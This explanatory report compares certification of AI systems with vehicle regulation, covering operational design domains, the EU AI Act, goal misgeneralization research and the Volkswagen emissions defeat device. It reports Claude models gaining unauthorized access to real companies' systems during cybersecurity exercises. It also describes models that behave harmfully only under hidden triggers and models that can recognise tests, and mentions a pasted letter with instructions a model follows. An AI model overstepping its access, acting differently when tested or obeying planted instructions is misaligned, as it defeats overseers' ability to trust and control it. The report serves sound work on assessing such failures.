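According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, a manufacturer's description of its ODD must include geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. The performance requirements are broad; for example, the system's driving must not cause a collision. Records of the UN negotiations, available on GlobalAutoRegs, show that the approach relies less on pass-or-fail tests than on the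 manufacturer's safety management, in-service monitoring and a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe.

The texts leave the form of the ODD fairly open. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group listed a common taxonomy for describing ODDs among the matters it had not addressed. Two manufacturers could therefore both comply but describe the same street in ways that are hard to compare. A follow-up group will meet from 7 December 2026, and the agenda on GlobalAutoRegs includes in-service monitoring and a 2026 edition of J3016.

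Under draft guidance summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, a manufacturer moving a system to a new area might not need to change the ODD if the area falls within the ODD's existing bounds and the manufacturer has considered the conditions there. It must amend the safety case if traffic laws or driving customs differ from those for which it has demonstrated compliance. The ODD describes the surroundings, and the safety case has to establish that the system behaves correctly in them. This distinction is useful because two cities can have identical roads and weather but different rules about what a driver must do.

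### Intended purpose compared with an ODD

The closest equivalent to an ODD in the EU AI Act is the intended purpose. Article 3 defines it as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use" that the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A provider could therefore make its intended purpose as detailed as an ODD, but the Act does not require providers to express the conditions as measurable attributes. The purpose "ranking applications for graduate jobs", for example, includes almost none.

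Under Article 10, training and test data must reflect the geographical, behavioral and functional setting of use as far as the purpose requires. Article 13 requires the instructions to disclose known or foreseeable circumstances that affect accuracy. Article 26 requires deployers to follow these instructions and, where they control the input data, to ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative.

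However, none of these provisions requires the system to detect that it has left its tested conditions and stop. The deployer has to notice this, usually without the tools to do so. For example, an employer knows whether it is using software to rank graduates, but it may not know that this year's applicants come from universities that were absent from the provider's test, and the software may keep ranking them without warning.

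The intended purpose limits what a system is used for, which a list of conditions does not. A landlord who used the same hiring software to choose tenants would be outside its purpose, even if the tenants' letters resembled job applications in every measurable way. A good boundary for an AI system would need to specify both the use and the conditions.

A general-purpose model does not even have a fixed use, since a company can offer the same model for translation, programming, medical questions and thousands of other tasks. Under Article 25, a company that puts such a system to a high-risk use, such as sorting job applicants, becomes the provider and must have it assessed. The assessment then has a definite purpose, though the company may know little about how the model was trained. A general chatbot, like a Level 5 vehicle, has an unlimited domain, so a claim about that domain does not rule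 out any use.

### Writing an ODD for a language model

Mukundan and colleagues propose a list of conditions for every claim, and Levy and Perl propose an officially fixed range of inputs. Both proposals, described earlier, would bring the assessment of language models closer to the practice in driving.

For an assistant that reschedules hospital appointments, such a list might permit German and English, registered patients, messages of up to 200 words, conversations of up to ten turns, one fixed model version and two tools, one that reads the calendar and one that moves an appointment. Ordinary software can check most of these items exactly. The topic is harder to check, because deciding whether "I can't come on Tuesday because my chest hurts" is a request to reschedule or a medical emergency requires another model, which can also be wrong.

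In experiments on this kind of exit detection, Priye and colleagues studied certified gates that had to decline requests outside the assistant's scope. The gates' precision fell well below the promised level when such requests became more common.

A deeper objection is that language has no set of attributes comparable to rain or visibility. Rain of 3 mm per hour lies between 2 and 4, and engineers have some physical grounds for expecting intermediate performance. Requests have no such scale. A model can treat two messages with the same language, length and topic differently because of a minor difference in form, as in the research that Levy and Perl cite. A patient's message might also be in range on every listed attribute and still include a pasted letter containing instructions that the model then follows.

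This objection is strong against any claim that a list of attributes makes untested messages similar to tested ones, but weaker against limits on what the system can do. If the hospital's assistant has no tool for issuing prescriptions, no message can make it issue one through the hospital's system. The military vehicle's 25 mph limit works similarly, because it reduces the harm from a mistake whatever the cause. The hospital could also replace free text with a menu, which would make the inputs countable but remove much of the reason for using a language model.

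An operational design domain (ODD) seems workable for a language-model product with a narrow job, few tools and a fixed version, as long as nobody treats it as proof that the product behaves uniformly inside the boundary. For open-ended chat, an ODD could record the test conditions but would exclude little of what users do.

### Why a wrong goal stays within range

Even a complete and perfectly enforced ODD does not address failures that arise from the goal the system is pursuing. Let *a*(*x*) be the list of attribute values in situation *x*, and let *A* be the permitted values. The ODD contains every situation for which *a*(*x*) lies in *A*, and an exit detector raises an alarm when *a*(*x*) leaves *A*. The detector's output depends only on the surroundings, so it contains no information about the system's goal.

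Two systems can behave identically in every test even though one pursues the intended goal and the other a proxy goal. If they meet a new situation inside the ODD where the two goals require different actions, the second system will do the wrong thing, possibly very competently. The detector will give the same reading for both and raise no alarm.

Adding attributes to an operational design domain helps only if someone already suspects which attribute distinguishes the intended goal from the learned one. In CoinRun, a video game used in research on this problem, an agent learned to run to the end of each level, where the coin had always been, and kept doing so after researchers moved the coin. If the domain had listed only the game's obstacles, enemies and scenery, every attribute would have stayed in range. The list would have had to include the coin's position, and only a developer who doubted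 that the agent was pursuing the coin would have had a reason to add it.

The school-bus recall is a partial example from real traffic. Waymo's engineers had deliberately given the software two aims, staying put for a loading school bus and keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, so it had not learned a wrong goal in the strict sense. But after the August release, in the words of Waymo's filing, the software came to "prioritize moving to avoid impeding vehicles" over remaining stationary. The failure required the two aims to conflict, which could happen on an approved street in good weather. Testers would have needed a scenario in which the car waits for a loading bus and also predicts that it is blocking that bus to find the failure before release. A list of roads, weather, light and traffic types would not have directed them to that scenario.

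## Goal misgeneralization in systems that pass their tests

Waymo's engineers chose both of the aims that conflicted when its vehicles encountered school buses. Developers who use reinforcement learning have less direct control over the goals their software pursues. They write a reward function that scores the software's actions, and a training algorithm adjusts the software, called an agent, over many attempts until it scores highly. If two goals would lead to the same high-scoring behavior in training, the scores do not favor the intended one.

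### Keeping the skill and losing the goal

A delivery robot trained on dry pavement might fall over when it first encounters snow. Or it might cross the snow easily but leave the parcel at the wrong house, because it had learned to look for a red door and the customer has repainted theirs. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) would call the fall a capability failure and the wrong delivery goal misgeneralization. They consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous because a competent agent can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent one only causes accidents.

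Their formal definition compares two explanations of what an agent did. Let *τ* be a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions in one run. One explanation is that the agent was pursuing some reward function *R*. The other is that it was a "device" *d*, a rule for acting that nobody optimized for any goal. Averaging over all candidates of each type, with prior weights *η*, gives

*p*agent(*τ*) = Σ *p*(*τ* | *R*) · *η*(*R*), summed over reward functions *R*, and

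*p*device(*τ*) = Σ *p*(*τ* | *d*) · *η*(*d*), summed over devices *d*.

Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little of the intended reward in the new environment and *p*agent is on average greater than *p*device for its trajectories there. The researchers checked this in a small grid world where any open square could be the goal. One policy reliably walked to the square where the goal had been in training, and its calculated probability of being an agent was 0.9999. The probability was 0.07 for another policy, which had memorized a route and got stuck when its starting square changed.

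Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments and that sensible prior weights for goals are hard to choose. In their other experiments, they therefore looked for a plausible proxy goal that explained the behavior.

They also give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, since otherwise it tends to memorize moves that work nowhere else. A proxy goal must also correlate with the intended goal in training and diverge from it later. Both conditions are easy to meet, because almost every real task requires varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, so a provider that complies will often have met the first condition.

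Under these conditions, failure depends on whether the training algorithm favors the proxy over the intended goal. This is more likely if the proxy relies on simpler features or brings more frequent feedback.

### Experiments with games

Langosco and colleagues ran most of their experiments in Procgen, a set of simple video games that generate new levels at random so that an agent cannot succeed by memorizing them. In CoinRun, the Procgen game described earlier, the agent earned a reward only for reaching the coin, which in training was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. After the researchers moved the coin, the agent kept running to the end of each level.

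The team made the wall permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going. But the "critic", the part of the agent that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall. So two parts of the same agent had learned different proxies for the coin.

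In one maze experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time (*n* = 102, excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). Training had not determined whether color or shape mattered, so this choice was a mistake only if the developer had meant the agent to look for lines.

In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The game had twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests in the test. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, though it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen. Collecting keys had been a good way to earn rewards in training,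 when keys were scarce, and the agent kept doing it even though it no longer needed them all.

The researchers also trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomizing its position in only 2% of training levels made the agents far more likely to go for the coin, and doing so in a larger share of levels increased this further.

### CoinRun as a certification file

Suppose a provider wants to certify that its CoinRun agent collects coins. It tests the agent on 299 new levels, all with the coin at the end, and the agent gets every coin. By the binomial calculation described earlier, the provider can claim a failure rate below 1%, and the claim is correct for levels of this kind.

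Now let *C* be the hypothesis that the agent seeks the coin and *E* the hypothesis that it runs to the end. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the test are

*P*(*C* | results) / *P*(*E* | results) = [*P*(*C*) / *P*(*E*)] · [*P*(results | *C*) / *P*(results | *E*)].

In every tested level, an agent that reaches the end also gets the coin. If an agent of either type completes a level with probability *s*, then the probability of completing *n* levels is *sⁿ* under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 for any *n*. A million levels would give an assessor a very precise estimate of *s*, but an assessor who started with even odds between the two hypotheses would still have even odds.

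Moving the coin can show whether an agent learned to seek it or to move right, but an agent that only moves right can still seem partly successful because many coins lie in its path. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent collected 59.13% of the coins, while a simple program that always moved right, with random jumps, collected 55.50%. The researchers think the agent did slightly better only because it was better at avoiding hazards. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

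Suppose a coin-seeking agent would collect 95% of moved coins and an end-running agent 55.5%. Each collected coin multiplies the odds in favor of coin-seeking by 1.7, so ten in a row multiply them by about 216. Each missed coin multiplies the odds in favor of end-running by about nine. Ten levels with a moved coin can therefore provide strong evidence of which goal the agent has, even though a million levels with the coin at the end would provide none.

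An agent that learned the wrong goal can pass even a test that includes levels with a moved coin if the provider reports only an average. Suppose 20 of 1,000 test levels have a moved coin, and an agent that always runs to the end of the level makes no other mistakes. It will miss about nine of the 20 moved coins. The upper limit on its overall failure rate is then 1.6%, so it would pass if the permitted rate were 2%. The provider would see the problem only by counting failures on those 20 levels separately.

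### Goals that training cannot tell apart

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version of this problem. It calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in every situation available for training. Suppose the first goal is the intended one, and in some other situation every policy that is best for the second goal does very badly at the first. The paper proves that a training method that may output any fully capable agent may then output one that pursues the second goal in new situations. Agents with either goal are optimal throughout training, so a method that selects only for capability cannot exclude either.

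The theorem proves that the failure is possible but does not show how likely it is. Real training algorithms are more likely to produce some agents than others, even when those agents are equally capable, and this bias may favor the intended goal or the proxy.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyze how such a bias can grow. They treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies with weights *wᵢ* and let training adjust only the weights. Policies that earn less than the best available reward *r*\* fade away. For two policies *i* and *j* that both earn *r*\*, the standard learning rule gives

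d/d*t* log(*wᵢ*/*wⱼ*) = (*wᵢ* − *wⱼ*) · (*r*\* − *r̄*),

where *r̄* is the average reward of the whole mixture. While *r̄* is below *r*\*, the policy with the larger weight increases its lead. In this simplified model, if running right starts out more likely than seeking the coin, training that rewards both equally will make it more dominant.

Friedl and colleagues also consider systems that people grade. Suppose a developer trains an agent to match a human engineer's labels of code as correct or faulty. The agent may learn to predict whether the code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. If every training label is right, the two policies score the same in training and differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the engineer makes mistakes in a pattern the agent can learn, every fully capable agent will predict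 the engineer. A conformity test with fallible graders has the same weakness, because its results cannot distinguish correct answers from answers the graders would accept.

### Predicting goals from the training history

Even if the training situations don't determine which goal a system learns, the rest of the training process may make some goals more likely than others. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict which ones. They trained agents to find an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained most of them in a second stage with another object as the goal. They put 108 of these agents in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object each agent reached first in 100 runs per pair.

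These agents had never had to choose between two objects in training, but their choices were mostly coherent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent prefers A to B with probability *σ*(score of A − score of B), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ). Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

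Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than color did. Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and the new one less.

Brown and Young's prediction method, latent policy gradients, describes each agent with ten numbers, one for each color and shape. An object's value is the sum of the numbers for its features, adjusted for how readily the network learns each feature. Training on an object raises its value toward a fixed level.

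A simplified example shows how an old goal can survive. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn, each feature's value starts at 0, and training raises the goal object's total value to a fixed level of 4. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" 2 each. The developer then trains the agent on a black cross, which already has a value of 2 from "cross". The remaining 2 is split equally, so "black" rises to 1 and "cross" to 3, while "red" stays at 2. The black cross is now worth 4, and the agent reaches it in 98% of mazes where it is the only object. But a red cross is worth 5, so an agent that finds both will choose the red one about 73% of the time. A test of the final task alone would not reveal this preference.

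Brown and Young fitted the method to 298 agents, including some that had trained with an irrelevant second object in the maze. It predicted the agents' choices better than the alternatives they tested. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also worked for agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order mattered less than the example might suggest. All the agents had the same network design and training algorithm, and all the tests were in mazes. If the findings hold for larger systems, an assessor could learn something from the training history that tests of the finished product on its intended task would miss.

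### Language models

Goal misgeneralization can occur without reinforcement learning. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues gave DeepMind's language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3. Each example had two unknown variables, and the computer prompted for their values before giving the answer. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were no unknowns, it still produced a question first, such as "What's 6?" The ten examples were equally consistent with asking only for missing values and with always asking something.

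Barzdukas and colleagues built a more extreme case. They first trained a small language model to imitate two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice answers multiple-choice questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, while Bob does the opposite. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to questions labeled A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%. On the same questions labeled B, it fell from 40% to zero, because the model now almost always responded as Alice. The model could still have answered them, since training on label B instead produced the reverse result. This artificial setup doesn't show how often such failures arise on their own, but it does show that a model can succeed in training and fail completely elsewhere.

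In a more realistic setting, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on recipes. The 20% of recipes that involved fish contained poisonous ingredients, and the rest were harmless. They then asked the model eight ordinary questions a hundred times each, and none of the answers was misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people. In a certification test, 800 answers with no failures would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.37%. But when they changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

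Further training on good examples did not fully solve the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure computer code, which on its own makes the model misaligned in many unrelated conversations. They then trained it on 10,000 helpful and harmless chats. Misaligned answers almost disappeared in standard tests, but were about ten times as common when the prompt asked for an answer formatted as code, though still only 0.41% of answers. Dubiński and colleagues also report that MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar dependence on context in 2025, in a model that had later been trained on human feedback.

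Unlike the CoinRun agent, whose reward was correct, these models had learned from harmful examples. Both cases pose much the same difficulty for an assessor. The standard questions lacked the features that triggered the bad behavior, and repeating them would not have added those features.

### Whether "goal" is the right word

A skeptic could say that the CoinRun agent has no goal and has only learned that moving right goes with reward. Langosco and colleagues compare the failure to failures in image classifiers and similar systems that depend on unreliable features, where they think goals are hard to separate from capabilities.

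The published examples also come from a selective search. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a companion post to the paper by Shah and colleagues, describes an attempt they left out. They guessed that a language model used to summarize news might learn that stating facts is important, and so invent facts when summarizing essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but the overall impression was that "it does weird stuff" and was not competently pursuing any goal.

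Even when a system behaves competently, it can be hard to tell whether a failure is goal misgeneralization. OpenAI's InstructGPT gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. Its developers had trained it to be helpful and harmless, but had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first. Some raters might therefore have scored such advice highly, in which case the fault lay in the reward and not in how the model generalized. Shah and colleagues suggest asking whether the raters would have preferred a polite refusal, a question that becomes harder to answer as systems grow more complicated.

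In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. The company's pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. Its investigation found recklessness and biased reasoning, but no goals beyond the assigned exercises. The word "goal" is flexible enough that someone could still attribute the incidents to a wrong goal, "solve the exercise at any cost", that had produced the same behavior as the intended goal in earlier tests. That description is not obviously wrong, but it adds little to the finding of recklessness.

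The objection is right that competent failure does not establish what is happening inside a system. The experiments above do not show that any agent represents its goal internally or would act to protect it. Langosco and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a learned process of internal optimization. Shah and colleagues use a broad definition that requires only behavior consistent with pursuing a goal, not an internal goal.

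Describing a system by its goal is useful for certification if it helps predict what the system will do in new situations. It does in the games. "Move right" correctly predicted that the agent would pass through the wall, and Brown and Young's scores predicted nearly nine in ten choices between unfamiliar pairs. The evidence is much weaker for language models. The fish and code results look more like habits tied to particular cues than like one goal pursued across situations, so an assessor should be cautious about predicting anything further from them.

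### Whether more varied tests are enough

The 2% result suggests that varying the tests and the training is a simple remedy. This works well when someone already suspects which feature matters, as with the attributes of an operational design domain.

Armstrong and colleagues needed even less information. Their company's proprietary algorithm used recordings from 50 levels with moved coins, without any reward information, to produce two candidate goals, reaching the end and getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. The agent collected 71.70% of moved coins after the right goal was selected and it was trained further, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. But the algorithm first needed recordings from levels with moved coins, and a provider testing a product before sale may not have equivalent data.

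Training on more varied levels does not help if the reward stays in the same place. The standard agent had already trained on 100,000 different levels, with varied obstacles and enemies, but the coin was always at the end. In one maze, Langosco and colleagues varied the position of the reward, a piece of cheese, within a region around its usual corner. The agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

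The tester's main difficulty is listing the attributes that always accompany the intended goal, since an attribute that has never varied is easy to overlook. Once these are listed, twenty kinds of test could separate twenty attributes from the goal one at a time, although a proxy that depends on a combination of attributes would need more.

A provider also cannot vary everything before launch. Barzdukas and colleagues built a second model from policies that answered questions labeled with years up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. Rewarding correct answers for 2025 and then for 2026 improved accuracy for each of those years in turn, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero. A tester in 2026 could have caught this model by typing "2027" into the prompt, but that would not work for a model whose behavior depended on actual events of 2027. It is also hard to vary whether a model is being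 tested or is in real use, which matters for models that can recognize a test.

Continued training after launch can correct some of these failures, but only after they have occurred. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to cut down trees in a simulated world and never stopped its training. It learned to cut the trees as fast as possible and wiped them out, although slower cutting would have brought more reward in the long run. The trees eventually grew back and the agent recovered. If the simulation had been changed slightly so that extinct trees never returned, the agent could not have recovered, however long it kept learning.

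## Laboratory emissions tests, the Volkswagen case and road testing

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that recognized the official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test, whereas nobody told the CoinRun agent to ignore the coin. Nearly 11 million diesel cars had such software, according to *10 years after Dieselgate* (2025), a fact sheet from the research organization International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT). The scandal led the EU to rebuild its emissions tests, so the case is evidence of how a certification test can fail and how far regulators can repair one.

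### Type approval on a fixed cycle

Before a carmaker can sell a mass-produced model in the EU, a national authority must approve its type. The manufacturer then certifies that every car it builds conforms to that type, much as under Modules B and C of general product law. Approval for exhaust gases long depended on one laboratory test, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC).

*Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others* (Cockerill, 2026), a judgment of London's High Court, describes the laboratory test. The car first stands for at least six hours in a room at 20 to 30 °C. A driver then follows a line on a screen while the wheels turn on rollers. The 11 km cycle has four identical city segments of 195 seconds each, with speeds up to 50 km/h, and a faster segment of 400 seconds that briefly reaches 120 km/h. Even at the cycle's strongest acceleration, a car would need 33 seconds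 to reach 100 km/h.

The laboratory collects the exhaust and calculates the average emissions per kilometer. The Euro 5 standard limited diesel cars to 180 mg/km of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm health and contribute to smog. Euro 6 lowered the limit to 80 mg/km.

With a fixed cycle, laboratories can compare results and manufacturers know exactly what they have to achieve. Legislators knew the cycle only roughly represented real driving. The 2007 regulation that introduced Euro 5 and Euro 6 mentioned that the cycle might need revision to make real emissions correspond to those in the test.

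### What the cycle rewards

Reducing NOx has drawbacks that drivers notice. One common method feeds some of the exhaust back into the engine, which lowers the combustion temperature so that less NOx forms. This also tends to increase soot and fuel consumption. Another method injects a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust, where a catalyst uses it to convert NOx into nitrogen and water. The more NOx the system treats, the sooner the AdBlue tank runs out, and manufacturers wanted a tank to last from one service to the next.

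Manufacturers therefore had reasons to turn these controls down wherever the rules allowed. All sides in the London case agreed that the numerical limits applied only during the NEDC. A European Parliament committee had foreseen the problem in the 1990s: "Manufacturers will of course design their vehicles to meet the test cycle."

The main legal safeguard was a ban on defeat devices. The 2007 regulation defines a defeat device as a design element that senses temperature, speed or any other parameter in order to change how the emission controls work, and that makes them less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect. It allows exceptions for protecting the engine and driving safely, for starting the engine, and for conditions that the test substantially includes.

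Many emissions-control choices are hard to classify as either ordinary engineering or fraud. Many diesel cars, for example, have a "thermal window", a range of temperatures outside which the engine recirculates less exhaust. Suppose a car reduces recirculation when the temperature falls below 15 °C. It will pass in a test room that is never colder than 20 °C and then pollute more through most of a northern winter. The manufacturer may have chosen this setting to keep soot from clogging a valve, to save fuel, or both, but the emissions are the same either way.

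### How Volkswagen's switch came to light

The ICCT hired West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on roads in and around San Diego, Los Angeles and San Francisco. The researchers used a measuring system about the size of a couple of shoe boxes, which they carried in the car. WVU Today, the university's news service, reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much NOx as the US standard allowed, and another emitted 5 to 20 times as much.

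Both Volkswagens met the standard in the usual laboratory tests run by the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator. In an earlier judgment, the High Court also described the affected cars as consistently producing far more NOx on the road than the tests had recorded (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2020).

Volkswagen at first blamed the gap between laboratory and road results on technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began recalling cars for a software update. The California regulator tested updated cars in 2015 and found only a limited improvement, so it varied its tests to find out why. The regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company gave an adequate explanation. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a defeat device.

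According to the EPA's notice of violation, dated 18 September 2015, the software distinguished a test from ordinary driving using the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In the federal test, a car runs through a known sequence of speeds on the rollers of a dynamometer while nobody steers. When the inputs matched that test, the software ran a "dyno calibration". Otherwise it ran a "road calibration", and NOx emissions rose to between 10 and 40 times the permitted level.

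The European version compared each drive with the NEDC test cycle. According to Cockerill, a car might start a journey in test mode but would switch to road mode once its acceleration did not fit the cycle, typically after a few seconds. In road mode it recirculated less exhaust and would have failed the test. Repeating the official test would not have revealed this, because the car would have run in test mode and passed again.

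By July 2026, Volkswagen had paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, according to Digi.no's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*.

Several governments then tested other manufacturers' cars. Britain's transport department found no switches like Volkswagen's, but many cars emitted far more on the road than the laboratory limits allowed. Germany's vehicle authority ran variations of the NEDC, for example with a warm engine, and found excess emissions in vehicles from every manufacturer it tested. The manufacturers' most common explanation was that they had to protect components.

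### Moving the test onto the road

In 2016 the EU began phasing in a Real Driving Emissions (RDE) test. A car carries portable measuring equipment on public roads for 90 to 120 minutes, covering roughly equal distances in town, on rural roads and on motorways. Traffic, hills and weather differ from trip to trip, so software has no fixed sequence of speeds to recognize. The EU also replaced the laboratory cycle with a longer, more demanding one that covers 23 km and reaches 131 km/h.

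At first, authorities only monitored the results of the road test. Binding limits followed, in the form of conformity factors. If the factor is *F* and the laboratory limit is *L*, a car may emit at most *F* × *L* on the road. For a Euro 6 diesel car, *L* is 80 mg/km, and the factor fell in three steps:

| Start for newly approved types | Start for all new cars | Factor | Road limit for NOx |
|---|---|---|---|
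| September 2017 | September 2019 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| January 2020 | January 2021 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| September 2023 | September 2024 | 1.1 | 88 mg/km |

A factor above 1 allows for the measurement error of portable equipment. The first one also gave manufacturers time to adapt.

Measurements on an earlier car show how much difference such a limit could make. In *Catching Defeat Devices*, Bernard, German and colleagues (2019) tested a Mercedes C200 approved under the older Euro 6 rules. In the laboratory, it passed the NEDC by a 15% margin. On the road, it emitted 6.5 times the laboratory limit. In four further runs on a route that met the RDE rules, it emitted between 2.6 and 7.3 times the limit, so every run would have failed even with the loosest factor. Lower emissions were already technically possible, since a Volkswagen Passat of the same generation produced much less NOx on the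 same route than a similar Mercedes, a C180.

The ICCT's measurements from European cities also suggest that new diesel vehicles became cleaner at about the time road tests were introduced. Most diesel vehicles from before 2018 still emit large amounts of NOx. Road tests probably contributed to the change, but fines, publicity and better catalysts came in the same years, so we can't tell from the timing alone how much each contributed.

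Manufacturers already had to show that cars in use still conformed after approval, but they did this by repeating the NEDC laboratory test, which a Volkswagen would have passed with its defeat software still installed. The EU added road tests to these checks, which cover cars up to five years old or 100,000 km, and allowed independent laboratories to carry them out.

Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, requires each country to test vehicles that are already on the market. Countries must run at least one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered in the previous year, and in larger countries at least a fifth of that minimum must be full emissions tests. A country that registers two million vehicles a year must therefore run at least 50 tests, including ten for emissions. The European Commission can run its own tests and impose fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle.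 Cars of one type have the same software, so testing a single well-chosen car can expose a switch in all of them. The small sample is therefore a less serious constraint than the number of types that authorities can examine.

Road tests reveal high emissions but not their cause. Since May 2016, manufacturers have therefore had to describe their normal emission strategy and every auxiliary strategy that modifies it, along with the conditions that trigger each one. By July 2017, they also had to declare that a vehicle contained no prohibited defeat device.

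### What road tests leave out

The road test covers a limited range of conditions, much like an operational design domain. The rules restrict temperature, altitude and speed, and require at least 16 km of each kind of driving, so the test gives little weight to a 3 km trip. Such trips matter because a catalyst that uses AdBlue typically has to reach about 180 °C before it works, and a short trip may end before then. The road test also doesn't help with pollutants that have no limit. Ammonia, which can escape from an overdosed AdBlue system, had no limit for cars under Euro 5 or Euro 6.

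Road test results also vary more than laboratory results. The C200's four results came from the same car on the same route, yet the highest was 2.8 times the lowest. A car with average emissions near the limit could pass one day and fail the next, so a single road test is less informative about such a car than about one far over the limit.

Software might detect even a road test, because the car has equipment on its exhaust and engineers may be reading data from its engine computer. When the EU introduced road testing, it ruled that a function that changes a car's emissions when this data is collected counts as a defeat device. Legislators thus expected that manufacturers might try to detect the test equipment once they could no longer detect the laboratory test cycle.

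### Sixteen million suspicious vehicles

The ICCT estimates that 16 million vehicles with suspicious emissions were still on European and UK roads in 2025. It considers these emissions consistent with the likely use of a prohibited defeat device, and calls such use almost certain for 11 million vehicles with extremely high emissions. It also cites an estimate that excess NOx from suspect vehicles will cause 205,000 premature deaths in Europe and the UK between 2009 and 2050.

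The High Court in London examined similar suspicions in a case with about 1.6 million claimants. The trial covered 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan, and roughly 40 alleged devices. On 10 July 2026, the judge, Cockerill, rejected most of the claims.

The judge's decision in the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026) rested mainly on the legal definition of a defeat device. She held that a defeat device must sense the test or its boundaries, and must operate in order to make the emission controls work better in the test than in other driving. According to the court's summary, proving that a strategy made the controls less effective outside the test was not enough.

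Cockerill's first reason was that the definition covers elements that sense something "for the purpose of" changing the controls, which she took to imply a specific aim. She also reasoned that the claimants' broader reading would have made nearly every Euro 5 and Euro 6 diesel illegal, since even a brief, tiny reduction in recirculation at −10 °C would have broken the rules. Finally, that reading would have made the early rules stricter in some respects than the road tests that legislators later introduced to tighten them.

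She also rejected the narrowest reading, under which the ban would cover only devices that recognize the exact test cycle. A manufacturer could then evade the ban by using a device that senses slightly wider conditions, such as a temperature range just larger than the test's. She therefore included devices whose settings are close to the test's boundaries without a good reason.

Ford compared optimizing for the test to giving the strongest possible answer to the criteria in a job advertisement. Cockerill partly agreed, saying that a manufacturer is not cheating if it knows the car would pass anyway and improves the result further. But if it never checked whether the car would pass with its ordinary settings, the improvement may indicate that it intended the car to perform differently for the test.

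Two strategies met her definition. Some Mercedes cars had a device that kept the engine cooler during the test. The claimants said this stopped the software from reducing recirculation. Cockerill found that the device detected the test, but that nobody had proved it affected emissions control. Some Peugeot-Citroën cars had a fuel-injection strategy that detected the test and made the emissions controls less effective. Leigh Day (2026), a law firm for the claimants, counts three of the 20 vehicles as having prohibited devices.

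The ruling is weaker evidence against the ICCT's estimate than the headline result suggests. The claimants had alleged test recognition for only about seven of the 40 devices, so most of the other allegations failed under the definition regardless of how the devices affected emissions. Cockerill also concluded that if she were wrong about the definition, most allegations would still fail, partly for lack of proof, but more would succeed, including at least one against each of the five manufacturers.

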